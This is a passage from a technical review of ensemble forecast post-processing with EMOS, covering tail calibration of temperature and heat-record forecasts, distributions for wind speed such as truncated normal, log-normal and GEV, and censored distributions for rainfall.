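| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The choice of distribution barely affects the probability of a value beyond two standard deviations, but it changes the probability beyond four by a factor of more than 20. No alternative to the normal distribution was best in every case. For 18-hour forecasts, the tails of Student's $t$ were too heavy, while the logistic distribution gave almost perfect calibration.

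### Two possible outcomes

On some days the temperature depends on a single yes-or-no event, such as whether morning fog clears. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely, the sunny one is 6 °C warmer, and the error around each has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The combined distribution has two peaks and a standard deviation of 3.4 °C. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 1.8% chance of a temperature more than 7 °C above the mean, but the true chance is 0.2%. The normal distribution therefore overstates the chance of extremes in this example, although it understates that chance when errors are heavy-tailed.

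A forecast with two possible scenarios does not always have two peaks. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, which is 3 °C in this example. This may be one reason why Jewson's kernel densities, which could represent two peaks, did not help. An average score also barely reflects the few days on which they would matter.

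### The heat-record study

The shape of the tail matters most when estimating the chance of unprecedented heat. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, examined how EMOS affects that probability. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to find the highest daily maximum temperature for each calendar month over 1979–2017 in 6,693 land areas on a 1.5-degree grid. They compared forecasts issued between 15 March and 31 December 2022 with these fixed records.

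The study applied EMOS to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and to two AI weather models, Google's WeatherNext 2, which has 64 members, and Pangu-Weather, which gives a single forecast. For Pangu-Weather, the spread among successive forecasts for the same day replaced the ensemble variance. Each fit minimised the CRPS over the previous 60 days of forecasts for a grid cell and its neighbours.

Their main measure of the tail is a ratio, the total probability that the forecasts gave to breaking a record divided by how often records actually fell. A ratio of 1 is right, and 2 means that the forecasts implied twice as many record-breaking cases as occurred. The results for the first seven days are:

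| Forecast | CRPS (K) | Record ratio | Brier score for records (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 | 0.37 | 25.0 |
| WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | 0.687 | 1.97 | 23.8 |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.023 | 1.09 | 28.2 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 0.815 | 2.81 | 30.0 |
| Pangu-Weather, raw | 1.163 | 0.67 | 29.7 |
| Pangu-Weather with EMOS | 0.796 | 2.93 | 29.7 |

EMOS cut the CRPS by 20 to 32%. However, it caused both AI models, which had underestimated the frequency of record heat, to overestimate it by a large margin, and it made the ECMWF ensemble's nearly correct frequency less accurate. When the corrected WeatherNext 2 forecasts gave a 6 to 10% chance of a record, they averaged 8.0%, but records occurred only 2.4% of the time.

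The overestimate grew with the height of the threshold:

| Threshold | Times exceeded | WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | ECMWF ensemble with EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile for the month | 307,394 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Record | 42,007 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Record + 0.5 standard deviations | 6,106 | 3.24 | 5.30 |
| Record + 1 standard deviation | 654 | 6.71 | 12.48 |

The standard deviation here is that of the month's daily maxima around their seasonal average. The last row is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 14.9 for WeatherNext 2. The 654 cases come from far fewer separate hot spells, because forecasts issued on different days for the same place and date count as separate cases. But even the lower end of the interval is a fourfold overestimate.

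EMOS did improve the record forecasts in some ways. With it, both ensembles more reliably gave higher probabilities to cases in which a record was broken than to cases in which none was. The Brier score also improved for WeatherNext 2, because the raw ensemble's probabilities had been much too low.

### How the average score hid the problem

The CRPS adds up contributions from all temperature thresholds, and those above the record contribute almost nothing. In the raw ECMWF forecasts, they accounted for 0.0020 K of the total of 1.023 K, about 0.2%. EMOS raised that part to 0.0021 K while it lowered the total by 0.208 K. The gain at ordinary temperatures was about 1,500 times the loss above the record, so minimising the total CRPS barely penalises errors in the far tail.

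If errors are normal, a forecast standard deviation that is 10% too large barely affects the average CRPS. But it makes the forecast probability of exceeding a value three standard deviations above the mean 2.4 times too high, and the probability for four standard deviations 4.4 times too high. Even this small error in the spread would produce the pattern in the study, where the ratio rises with the threshold.

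It is unknown whether the spread caused the overestimate, because Wang and colleagues did not separate its effect from two others. EMOS could also have raised the record probabilities by shifting the mean upwards, or by using a normal upper tail where the real one is shorter. Heavy-tailed errors are an unlikely explanation, because a normal distribution would then give extremes too little probability. Replacing the normal distribution with a logistic one of the same mean and variance would make the overestimate worse.

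One result suggests that the normal shape is not the main problem. Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network, spatially conditioned tail-aware calibration (STAC), to correct Pangu-Weather. In an exploratory run with a normal output distribution, its record ratio was 1.06, compared with 1.01 with its usual flexible output. This is only weak evidence, because it was a single training run and the network uses far more information than EMOS, including the state of the land surface.

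The training data and the link function may matter too. A second version of EMOS for Pangu-Weather, fitted to three years of forecasts expressed as anomalies, had almost the same CRPS as the 60-day version, 0.793 against 0.796 K. Its record ratio was 1.85 instead of 2.93, although both versions use normal distributions.

The study covers one main year on a coarse grid and takes each day's maximum from four temperatures, so the ratios may differ for records at weather stations. Results for 2020, used as a check, were in the same direction, with a ratio of 4.89 for the ECMWF ensemble after 60-day EMOS.

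### Correcting a single threshold

If a user cares about one threshold, such as the existing record, isotonic regression can further correct the EMOS probabilities for that threshold. It fits a non-decreasing step function that maps past forecast probabilities to the observed frequencies. In the example above, it would change a forecast of 8% to about 2.4%.

Wang and colleagues fitted such a function to the previous 60 days of corrected WeatherNext 2 forecasts, pooling all land areas. The record ratio fell from 1.97 to 0.97 and the Brier score from 23.8 to 21.0. The much more complex STAC had a Brier score of 21.2, a difference within the uncertainty of the comparison.

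The isotonic correction applies to only one threshold. Each threshold needs its own function, and separately fitted functions can give inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher probability for 41 °C or more than for 40 °C or more. Because the function never decreases, it also cannot improve the ranking of cases. If EMOS gives a higher probability to a case without a record than to one with a record, the correction can at best make the two probabilities equal.

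### Judging only the extremes

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why testing forecasts of extremes only on days when an extreme occurred is misleading. In its simulation, a number $\mu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues a standard normal distribution. The "extremist" knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to the forecast mean.

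| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but beats the perfect forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes are partly due to luck that no forecaster could foresee, so even perfect forecasts look too low. For example, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averages only 0.67.

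Selecting cases by outcome also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. If only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters do best by cutting off the part of the distribution below the threshold and rescaling the rest so that its total probability is one, which amounts to predicting an extreme every day. False alarms are not penalized because days without an extreme are not scored. The effect is weaker when the weather is highly predictable, since luck then plays a smaller part.

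In the heat-record study, WeatherNext 2 with EMOS had a smaller loss than STAC when a record was broken. Those cases added 12.2 to its Brier score and 16.1 to STAC's. All other cases added 11.5 and 5.1 respectively, because WeatherNext 2 with EMOS kept giving records too much probability. STAC was better overall, but someone who looked only at the broken records would have preferred the forecast that overstated their probability.

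Selecting cases by forecast avoids this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts with similar values and averaging the outcomes in each group, as in the comparison of 8.0% with 2.4%.

### Scores and penalties for the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the table emphasises extremes without discarding any cases. It inserts a weight $w(z)$ into the usual integral:

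$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

If $w(z)$ is 1 above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it, the score counts only the forecast probabilities of exceeding $r$ or any higher threshold. Days that stay below $r$ still count, so false alarms worsen the score. The weight depends on the threshold $z$ and not on the outcome $y$, so the score remains proper and the perfect forecaster again scores best on average.

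*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) applies scores of this kind to Swiss temperature forecasts. The work was motivated partly by concern that post-processing might pull forecasts towards the average and so make extremes harder to forecast. In the heat-record study the error was in the opposite direction, which a weighted score can also detect. The part of the ECMWF ensemble's CRPS above the record is a threshold-weighted CRPS, and it rose after EMOS.

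With a sharp cut-off, the weighted score is the same for two forecasts that agree above $r$ and differ below it. A weight that rises smoothly solves this. The weighted score also separates good forecasts less clearly. In the simulation, the perfect and unconditional forecasters differ by 0.11 on the ordinary CRPS but by only 0.001 on the weighted one.

Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted scores make it easier to show that one forecast is better than another. They compared a correct normal distribution with a Student's $t$ distribution of the same variance, using samples with about five observations expected in the tail. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests based on weighted scores. Much of this follows from a theorem by Neyman and Pearson. When one of the two distributions is the true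 one, the most powerful test uses the likelihood of all the data, and weighted scores leave out most of the data.

The training target can also include a tail-weighted score, as STAC's does. Without it, STAC's record ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.14 in the first week and from 1.09 to 1.34 on days 8 to 10. The effect on the Brier score was too small to be sure of. On days 8 to 10, STAC ranked cases less well than WeatherNext 2 with EMOS and had a worse CRPS (1.417 K against 1.242 K), although the two start from different weather models.

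A forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows this with the "unfocused" forecaster from the earlier simulation, who mixes the correct distribution with a shifted copy and still gets a flat PIT histogram. If the correct distribution is standard normal, the chance of exceeding 3 is 0.13%, but the forecasts give 0.64% on average, almost five times as high. A forecast is calibrated in the tail if outcomes exceed high thresholds as often as it predicts and by amounts that match its distribution. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) builds this requirement into the fitting by adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the average score.

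## Wind speed

Wind speed cannot be negative, but a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. If an EMOS forecast is normal with a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, zero lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the forecast probability of a negative wind speed is 16%. With a mean of 10 m/s and the same standard deviation, that probability is less than one in a million, so the problem only affects forecasts of light winds.

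The usual remedy is truncation, which removes the part of the distribution below zero and rescales the rest so that its total probability is one. For $z\ge 0$, the cumulative distribution function becomes

$$F(z)=\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)}.$$

Cutting off the low values raises the mean of what is left to

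$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}.$$

In the example, the forecast mean is $2+2\times0.242/0.841$, or 2.58 m/s, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.59 m/s. The parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are no longer the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, so statisticians call them the location and the scale.

Truncating a normal forecast at zero after fitting it raises its mean, by almost 0.6 m/s if the mean and standard deviation were both 2 m/s. The fit therefore has to allow for the truncation. With the same scale of 2 m/s, a truncated forecast has a mean of 2 m/s if its location is about 0.96 m/s. For even lighter winds, the location can be negative while the mean stays positive.

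### The truncated normal model

Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, adapted EMOS in this way. Their forecast is

$$\mathcal{N}_0\big(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\;c+dS^2\big),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the truncation at zero. The link functions are the same as for temperature, and if the members are interchangeable, the location is $a+b\bar x$. In light winds, $a$ and $b$ do not have their usual meaning as a bias correction, because they set the location and not the mean.

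The CRPS still has a closed form, so fitting is fast. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $p=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that remains after truncation, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{\sigma}{p^2}\left[z\,p\,\big(2\Phi(z)+p-2\big)+2\varphi(z)\,p-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

When the location is far above zero, $p$ is almost 1 and this becomes the formula for the normal distribution.

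The truncated normal is still the standard choice. Lakatos uses it in her 2026 comparison, as does *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026), which fits one set of coefficients for all stations, using data from the previous 35 days. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* makes the logarithm of the scale depend on the ensemble's standard deviation and adds the day of the year as a predictor.

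### Thin tails in strong winds

The truncated normal is noticeably skewed only when truncation at zero removes a substantial part of the distribution. When the location parameter is several times the scale parameter, truncation removes almost nothing, and the forecast is practically a normal distribution with thin, symmetric tails. This happens in strong winds, when users most need a reliable upper tail.

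The truncated normal distribution often gives too little probability to high wind speeds. Scheuerer and Möller found that the upper tail of their truncated normal forecasts for Germany was somewhat too light. In another German data set, intervals that should have contained 96.1% of the daily wind maxima contained only 92.2%.

The table shows how much the choice of distribution matters for a forecast with a mean of 12 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s:

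| Distribution | Above 18 m/s | Above 21 m/s | Above 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Truncated logistic | 2.6% | 0.43% | 0.07% |
| Gamma | 3.4% | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| Log-normal | 3.8% | 0.83% | 0.16% |
| Generalized extreme value, shape 0.1 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The chance of wind speeds above 18 m/s less than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while the chance of speeds above 24 m/s grows by a factor of about 200.

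### Log-normal, gamma and truncated logistic

A variable has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normal, so it can never be negative. Baran and Lerch (2014), in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, link the ensemble to the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the wind speed itself:

$$m=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\bar x,\qquad v=\beta_0+\beta_1S^2.$$

The parameters of the normal distribution for the logarithm then follow from

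$$\mu=\log\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{v+m^2}},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{v}{m^2}\right)}.$$

The coefficients regain their plain meaning, the upper tail is heavier, and the CRPS again has a closed form.

The log-normal is weaker in light winds because its density drops to zero as the wind speed approaches zero. With a mean and standard deviation of 2 m/s, a log-normal forecast gives a 2% chance of a wind below 0.25 m/s, while a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 12%. Where near-calm conditions are common, the log-normal's errors in light winds can therefore offset its gains in strong winds.

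Scheuerer and Möller tested the gamma distribution, which is also positive and skewed, and a logistic distribution truncated at zero. For noon forecasts with a 70-day training window, the CRPS was 0.683 m/s for the gamma, 0.680 for the truncated normal and 0.676 for the truncated logistic. The order was nearly the same at other hours and window lengths. The gamma fitted the upper tail better than the truncated normal did, but it gave very light winds too little probability. The truncated logistic had almost flat PIT histograms, because it is less skewed than the gamma and has heavier tails than the truncated normal. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) uses the truncated logistic for German wind gusts.

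### Extreme-value distributions

Many wind forecasts are for the highest speed of the day. Extreme value theory shows that the maximum of many independent values tends towards a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution,

$$G(z)=\exp\!\big(-t^{-1/\xi}\big),\qquad t=1+\frac{\xi\,(z-\mu)}{\sigma}.$$

The shape parameter $\xi$ controls the upper tail, which is heavy when $\xi$ is positive. The theory suggests this distribution for daily maxima but doesn't guarantee that it fits, because wind speeds in successive hours are far from independent.

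In *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir built an EMOS model on it for daily maxima in Germany. They let a selection algorithm choose the predictors. It nearly always included the ensemble mean in the formulas for both the location and the scale, while the ensemble variance had less than a 0.1% probability of belonging in either. Their link functions are therefore

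$$\mu=\mu_0+\mu_1\bar x,\qquad \sigma=\sigma_0+\sigma_1\bar x,$$

with one value of $\xi$ for all forecasts in a fit. The forecast widens as the expected wind gets stronger, whether or not the members agree. The fitted tail was heavy in about 99.5% of the cases.

This model again allows negative wind speeds, because a GEV distribution can extend below zero. With a mean and standard deviation of 2 m/s and a shape of 0.1, the probability of a negative speed is 10%. This hardly mattered in the German data, where that probability exceeded 1% in about one forecast in a thousand and never exceeded 5%.

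It mattered much more in a larger test by Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*. They corrected ECMWF forecasts of daily maximum wind from 2014 to 2018 for 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia, at lead times of 1 to 15 days. On average, the GEV forecasts gave negative wind a probability of about 2.5%, and in one forecast in a hundred it was above 28 to 33%, depending on the lead time. Baran and colleagues consider this a problem for operational use. Their remedy is to truncate the GEV distribution at zero as well:

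$$G_0(z)=\frac{G(z)-G(0)}{1-G(0)}\quad\text{for } z\ge0.$$

Even so, the untruncated version had the better CRPS in this test. The CRPS squares the probability below each threshold, so it hardly penalises negative wind speeds. A probability of 2.5% adds less than 0.001 m/s to the score for each metre per second of negative speeds that it covers. Truncation also raises the probability of all positive speeds, which can do more harm than the negative speeds did. Censoring, the usual treatment for rain, would assign the probability of negative speeds to a speed of exactly zero and leave the rest of the distribution unchanged, which can only improve the CRPS.

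### Switching and mixing

The truncated normal does well in light and moderate winds and the heavier-tailed distributions in strong ones, so Lerch and Thorarinsdottir also tried using both. Their switching model uses a truncated normal if the ensemble median is below a threshold and a GEV distribution otherwise. They fitted each part only to training cases on its own side of the threshold. The best threshold was between 7 and 8 m/s, so the model used the GEV for roughly the windiest fifth of the forecasts. Baran and Lerch built the same kind of model but replaced the GEV with a log-normal distribution, which, unlike the GEV, rules out negative wind speeds.

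Switching has a few drawbacks:

- The forecast can jump at the threshold. With a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the chance of more than 14 m/s is 0.13% for the truncated normal and 0.83% for the log-normal. A tiny change in the ensemble median can move a forecast from one to the other.
- The threshold has to be found separately for each ensemble. For the log-normal version it was 8.0 m/s in Germany, 5.7 in the Pacific Northwest and 6.9 in Hungary.
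- Splitting the training data leaves fewer cases for each part. The Hungarian data came from only ten stations, so Baran and Lerch had to fit both parts to all of it.

A mixture avoids the jump. In *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, the forecast density is a weighted average of a truncated normal density $g$ and a log-normal density $h$,

$$\psi(x)=\omega\,g(x)+(1-\omega)\,h(x),$$

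and a single search estimates the weight $\omega$ along with all the other coefficients. Baran and Lerch fitted the mixture both by CRPS, which is slow because there is no closed formula, and by maximum likelihood. On the German data, the two methods gave forecasts of similar quality but almost uncorrelated weights, with a correlation of 0.06. The weight therefore reveals little about how well either distribution suits the day.

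Mixing also improved calibration. Baran and Lerch drew random samples of 2,500 German forecasts and tested whether the PIT values were evenly spread. The test rejected an even spread in every sample for the truncated normal, log-normal and switching models, in 68% of samples for the mixture fitted by CRPS, and in 25% for the mixture fitted by likelihood. As with temperature, the likelihood fit gave wider intervals and a slightly worse CRPS.

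A method that takes less computation is to fit the two distributions separately and then estimate only the weight for combining them. Baran and Lerch (2017) tested five versions of this method in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*. In the Pacific Northwest, these versions lowered the CRPS from 1.114 m/s for the truncated normal to between 1.106 and 1.111, and the full mixture lowered it to 1.100. In Hungary, none of the five beat the truncated normal.

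### How much the choice of distribution matters

Most of these models have been tested on the same three data sets, each covering about a year:

- **Germany:** one-day forecasts of daily maximum wind from ECMWF's 50 members at 228 stations, with 83,220 cases.
- **Pacific Northwest:** two-day forecasts of maximum wind over 12 hours from an eight-member ensemble at 101 stations, with 27,481 cases.
- **Hungary:** 42-hour forecasts of wind at a given moment from an 11-member ensemble in ten cities, with about 3,150 cases.

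The table combines the results of Baran and Lerch with those of Baran, Szokol and Szabó. The columns for strong winds show the threshold-weighted CRPS above the stated speed, which is roughly the 90th percentile of the observations. All scores are in m/s.

| Forecast | Germany, CRPS | Germany, above 10 m/s | Pacific Northwest, CRPS | Pacific Northwest, above 9 m/s | Hungary, CRPS | Hungary, above 6 m/s |
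|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.263 | 0.211 | 1.353 | 0.175 | 0.803 | 0.112 |
| Truncated normal | 1.045 | 0.200 | 1.114 | 0.150 | 0.738 | 0.102 |
| Log-normal | 1.037 | 0.198 | 1.114 | 0.149 | 0.741 | 0.102 |
| GEV | 1.034 | 0.195 | 1.100 | 0.145 | 0.737 | 0.098 |
| Truncated GEV | 1.031 | 0.194 | 1.099 | 0.145 | 0.736 | 0.099 |
| Switching, log-normal | 1.033 | 0.191 | 1.105 | 0.149 | 0.737 | 0.101 |
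| Switching, GEV | 1.033 | 0.191 | 1.105 | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.098 |
| Mixture, fitted by CRPS | 1.030 | 0.194 | 1.105 | 0.147 | 0.736 | 0.100 |

Correcting the raw ensemble with the truncated normal lowered the CRPS by 17% in Germany, 18% in the Pacific Northwest and 8% in Hungary. Replacing the truncated normal with the best of the other distributions lowered it by only a further 1.4%, 1.3% and 0.4%, respectively. These further gains are slightly overstated, because the best distribution was chosen after seeing the test results.

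In strong winds, the choice of distribution matters more. Above 10 m/s in Germany, the truncated normal improved on the raw ensemble by 5%, and the switching models improved on the truncated normal by another 4.5%. Above 15 m/s, the raw ensemble scored 0.043, the truncated normal 0.042 and the switching models 0.039, so changing the distribution helped more than the basic correction. But such scores depend on very few days. Baran, Szokol and Szabó give a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.062 for the truncated normal's 0.042. The difference between two models is more certain than this interval suggests, because both do badly on the same stormy days, but one year contains few independent storms.

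Heavier tails also make the forecasts less sharp. In Germany, the GEV model's 96.1% prediction intervals contained 94.8% of the observations, compared with 92.2% for the truncated normal, but they were 29% wider.

The ranking in strong winds was different in the larger test at 1,059 stations. The GEV model had the best CRPS, but from the fourth day on, the truncated normal was best at all three high thresholds (6, 7 and 9 m/s). The log-normal did much worse.

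The fitting method may explain this. In the three smaller data sets, each fit used one set of coefficients for all stations, and pooling calm and windy stations can itself produce heavy tails. In the larger test, Baran and colleagues fitted each station separately on the previous 100 days, so a thin-tailed distribution may have been enough. A shape parameter is also hard to estimate from 100 cases. Baran and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete, because Scheuerer and Möller adjusted the bias and error variance for each station and still found the truncated normal's upper tail too light.

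Later work also gives little reason to abandon the truncated normal. In *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, Baran and Baran (2021) corrected forecasts of wind speed 100 m above the ground, near the height of turbine hubs, for three Hungarian wind farms. With separate coefficients for each farm, the truncated normal lowered the CRPS by 10.3% from the raw ensemble's, the log-normal by 9.5% and the truncated GEV by 9.1%. A small neural network that set the parameters of a truncated normal lowered it by 11.1%. Its location parameters were almost the same as those from EMOS, so the improvement came from its more flexible formula for the scale.

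Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, compared the truncated normal, log-normal and GEV distributions and mixtures of them on winter forecasts for the Netherlands. In their mixtures, the weight depends on the forecast wind speed $X$ through $\omega=1/(1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta X)})$, so the model moves gradually from one distribution to the other instead of switching abruptly. They had expected the heavier-tailed distributions to do better in extreme winds, but the choice of distribution made no significant difference.

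### Training for strong winds

Another way to improve forecasts of strong winds is to keep the distribution and change the score that the fit minimises. Wessel and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, fitted EMOS by minimising the threshold-weighted CRPS. According to Hakvoort and colleagues, the study used two-day forecasts from an 18-member ensemble for the UK. Forecasts of extreme winds improved, but those of moderate winds got worse.

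EMOS has only a few coefficients and uses the same ones for calm days and storms. If the fit raises the scale to give storms more probability, it can also widen the forecasts for ordinary days. Wessel and colleagues call this the body-tail trade-off. To address it, they either minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary and threshold-weighted scores, or fit one model to each score and average the two forecast distributions.

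Hakvoort and colleagues instead used a smooth weight, $w(z)=c+\Phi\big((z-m)/s\big)$, which rises gradually around the speed $m$. The constant $c$ keeps ordinary winds in the score. They tuned $c$, $m$ and $s$ by cross-validation to balance performance at low and high wind speeds. For linear models like EMOS, improving forecasts of extremes still made forecasts of ordinary winds clearly worse. The best convolutional neural networks, which use the forecast wind over an area around the station, improved on extremes without getting significantly worse at other speeds. The best weights differed between models, so each model needs its own tuning.

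## Rain and snow

Rain is harder to correct than temperature or wind because many observations are exactly zero and the amounts above zero are strongly skewed, with many light falls and a few very heavy ones. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (Szabó, Gascón and Baran, 2022) covers daily rainfall across Europe in one summer. Of the observations used to check five-day forecasts, 36.5% exceeded 0.1 mm, 11.6% exceeded 5 mm and 5.5% exceeded 10 mm.

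A normal distribution has the wrong shape for rain and snow amounts. The truncated distributions used for wind do not fit either, because they give no probability to a value of exactly zero. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions*, also point out that forecasts become more uncertain as the expected amount grows, and that heavy falls are so rare that learning to correct forecasts of them can take a very long record.

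### Censoring at zero

The usual solution is censoring. The forecaster starts with a continuous distribution that extends below zero and moves all the probability below zero onto zero itself, whereas truncation discards it. If the original distribution has the cumulative distribution function $F$, the censored one has

$$\tilde F(y)=\begin{cases}F(y), & y\ge 0,\\ 0, & y<0,\end{cases}$$

so the chance of no rain is $F(0)$. A single distribution then covers both whether it will rain and how much.

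The choice of distribution still matters. Take a gamma distribution with shape 1 and scale 4 mm, which has a mean and a standard deviation of 4 mm, and shift it down by 1 mm. Its mean is now 3 mm. The table compares it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, after censoring both at zero:

| Event | Shifted gamma | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | 22% | 23% |
| More than 5 mm | 22% | 31% |
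| More than 10 mm | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| More than 15 mm | 1.8% | 0.13% |
| More than 20 mm | 0.5% | 0.001% |

The two forecasts give the same chance of a dry day, but the one that uses the gamma distribution gives about 500 times as much probability to more than 20 mm.

Censoring also lets one parameter raise the chances of both no rain and heavy rain. If the standard deviation of the gamma distribution rises from 4 to 6 mm while its mean and the shift stay the same, the chance of no rain rises from 22% to 41%, and the chance of more than 20 mm from 0.5% to 2.6%. Both chances should rise when a shower forecast is more uncertain, because the shower may miss the gauge or drop heavy rain on it.

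The probability at zero complicates the usual checks on calibration. On a dry day the PIT value has no single definition, so researchers draw it at random between zero and the forecast chance of no rain. Central intervals also contain more outcomes than their stated level. In the example, a 78% interval should leave out 11% at each end, but its lower limit is zero because the chance of no rain is 22%. The interval therefore contains 89% of outcomes even if the forecast is perfect.

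### Predicting the uncertainty

For rain, the variance of the ensemble members is a weak predictor of the forecast error. Suppose all members forecast between 0 and 3 mm on one day and between 19 and 22 mm on another, with the same variance. The forecast can easily be wrong by 10 mm on the second day, but rarely on the first. A formula that uses only the ensemble variance gives both days the same uncertainty.

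*Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (Baran and Nemoda, 2015) compares several formulas for the variance, using forecasts for the Pacific Northwest and Hungary. A linear function of the ensemble mean worked significantly better than formulas based on the ensemble variance or the average difference between members. Adding the ensemble variance to the formula with the mean brought no improvement.

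In Scheuerer and Hamill's forecasts for the United States, however, the members' spread improved the scores in the cool season, when large weather systems bring most of the rain. In the warm season it added nothing, and at longer lead times it made the forecasts worse, probably through overfitting. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) uses the ensemble's standard deviation as a predictor, and its corrected forecasts of daily rain were calibrated on average.

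The share of members that forecast rain adds information that the mean lacks. Ten members that all forecast 3 mm have the same mean as seven dry members and three with 10 mm, but a dry day is much more likely in the second case. In the US, using this share as a predictor improved the forecasts slightly in every month.

### The censored extreme-value model

Scheuerer built his model on the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which forecasters also use for daily wind maxima. Rainfall totals are not maxima, so extreme value theory gives no reason to choose it here. It suits rain because it is skewed to the right and can have a heavy upper tail. He censored it at zero and linked its parameters to the ensemble by

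$$m=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\bar x+\alpha_2\,p_0,\qquad \sigma=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{MD}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean, $p_0$ the share of members without rain and MD the mean difference,

$$\mathrm{MD}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}|x_k-x_l|,$$

which reacts less than the variance to one extreme member. The parameter $m$ is the mean of the distribution before censoring, and the location follows from

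$$\mu=m-\sigma\,\frac{\Gamma(1-\xi)-1}{\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is the shape parameter and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Scheuerer used $m$ because raising $\sigma$ at a fixed $\mu$ moves the whole distribution towards heavier rain, whereas raising it at a fixed $m$ spreads the probability more evenly in both directions. The shape $\xi$ is the same for all forecasts in a fit and must lie between −0.278 and 1, which guarantees a positive skew and a finite mean.

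The CRPS again has a closed form. With $p_0^*=G(0)$ and $p_y=G(y)$, the GEV probabilities of staying at or below zero and the observation $y$, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{CRPS}={}&(\mu-y)(1-2p_y)+\mu\,p_0^{*2}-\frac{2\sigma}{\xi}\Big[1-p_y-\Gamma_l(1-\xi,-\ln p_y)\Big]\\&+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[1-p_0^{*2}-2^{\xi}\,\Gamma_l(1-\xi,-2\ln p_0^*)\Big],\end{aligned}$$

where $\Gamma_l$ is the lower incomplete gamma function.

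Scheuerer tested the model on six-hour rainfall at about 1,130 German gauges in 2011, using a 20-member ensemble with a 2.8 km grid. The raw forecasts were already good, and EMOS lowered their CRPS by 5.4%.

Much of the remaining error came from rain in the wrong place. A model may forecast a thunderstorm correctly but put it 30 km too far east, which makes the forecast for a single gauge look badly wrong. Scheuerer therefore replaced each member's value at the gauge with a weighted average over all grid points within a radius $r$, where a point at distance $d$ has a weight proportional to $1-(d/r)^2$. He also added a predictor to the formula for $\sigma$ that measures how much the forecast rain varies within this neighbourhood. All year round, its coefficient was higher than the one for the difference between members, which suggests that misplaced rain accounts for a large part of the uncertainty.

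Averaging forecasts within a radius of 60 km worked best and raised the improvement over the raw ensemble from 5.4% to 7.2%. This also spreads mountain rain into the valleys. Dividing each forecast by the local average rainfall before averaging, and multiplying by it afterwards, raised the improvement to 7.6%.

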